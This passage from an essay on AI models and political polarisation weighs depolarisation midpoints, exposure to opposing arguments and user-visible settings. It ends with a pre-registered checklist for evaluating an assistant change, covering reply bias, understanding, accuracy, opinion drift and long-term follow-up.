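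Walter's midpoint is harder to justify. On Ukraine, it meant the existing policy, so reducing polarisation meant winning support for the status quo. The midpoint also depends on which options the scale's writer includes. The middle of a scale from no rent control to a freeze on all rents is a moderate cap, but if the scale ends at a moderate cap, the middle is a very weak one. Walter acknowledges that people agree on depolarisation only until someone names a specific position, and that partisans or foreign governments could use the same technique for their own ends.

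Showing users a wider range of arguments is easier to defend than moving them to a chosen position, because a tenant can hear her landlord's best case and still reject it. But someone must still decide which arguments to include. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests using public opinion data to find the main positions instead of assuming that every issue has two sides.

Users should also be able to see and change the setting. Free Systems quotes US government guidance that developers should not build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. A visible setting such as "mention views I haven't considered" would leave the decision with the tenant. Some methods may become less effective when users know about them, as persuasion did after Orchinik and Rand's warning. If a method stops working once users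 know about it, developers have a good reason not to use it.

### A checklist for accepting a change

Suppose a developer wants the assistant to raise a missing opposing argument every few turns. The developer should set the standards for judging this change before seeing any results, and compare people who use the new version with people who use the ordinary assistant and people who have conversations about something else.

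"Must not worsen" should mean that the data rule out a loss larger than some limit, because a small study can easily find no significant harm. In Naveed and Fain's writing study, the 95% interval for the accuracy-first version's effect on final emails ran from −0.13 to +0.18 points on a five-point scale, which rules out a loss of 0.2 points. The interval for its effect on satisfaction ran from −0.90 to −0.39, so the version would fail any limit below 0.90.

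1. *The replies should bend less.* In a flipped-view audit of twenty turns with memory on, the difference between the replies to the tenant and the landlord should shrink, and the replies should cover more of the arguments on a prepared list.
2. *Users should know more of the other side's case.* A month later, the tenant should be able to list more opposing arguments than a user of the ordinary assistant, in terms that landlords accept as fair. This is the main test, since Tarvirdians and colleagues showed that exposure can widen without better understanding.
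3. *Accuracy must not fall.* The assistant should still give one answer where the facts are settled, and change its answer when a user brings good evidence.
4. *The average view must not drift toward the assistant's own position.* If it moves, compare it with the views of people who read balanced material without AI.
5. *Relations between the camps must not worsen.* Measure warmth toward each side separately, because a lower polarisation score can mean that people like their own side less. Include support for democratic norms.
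6. *People must keep using it.* Set the largest acceptable drop in satisfaction and use in advance, and keep surveying people who quit.
7. *Follow users for at least eight weeks of ordinary use, and survey them again a month after the change ends.* Most of the effects in Kim and colleagues' experiment had vanished after a month, while Walter's had not. The 14-day follow-up in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which tested Socratic conversations with a chatbot on 400 people, would be too short to tell these two patterns apart.
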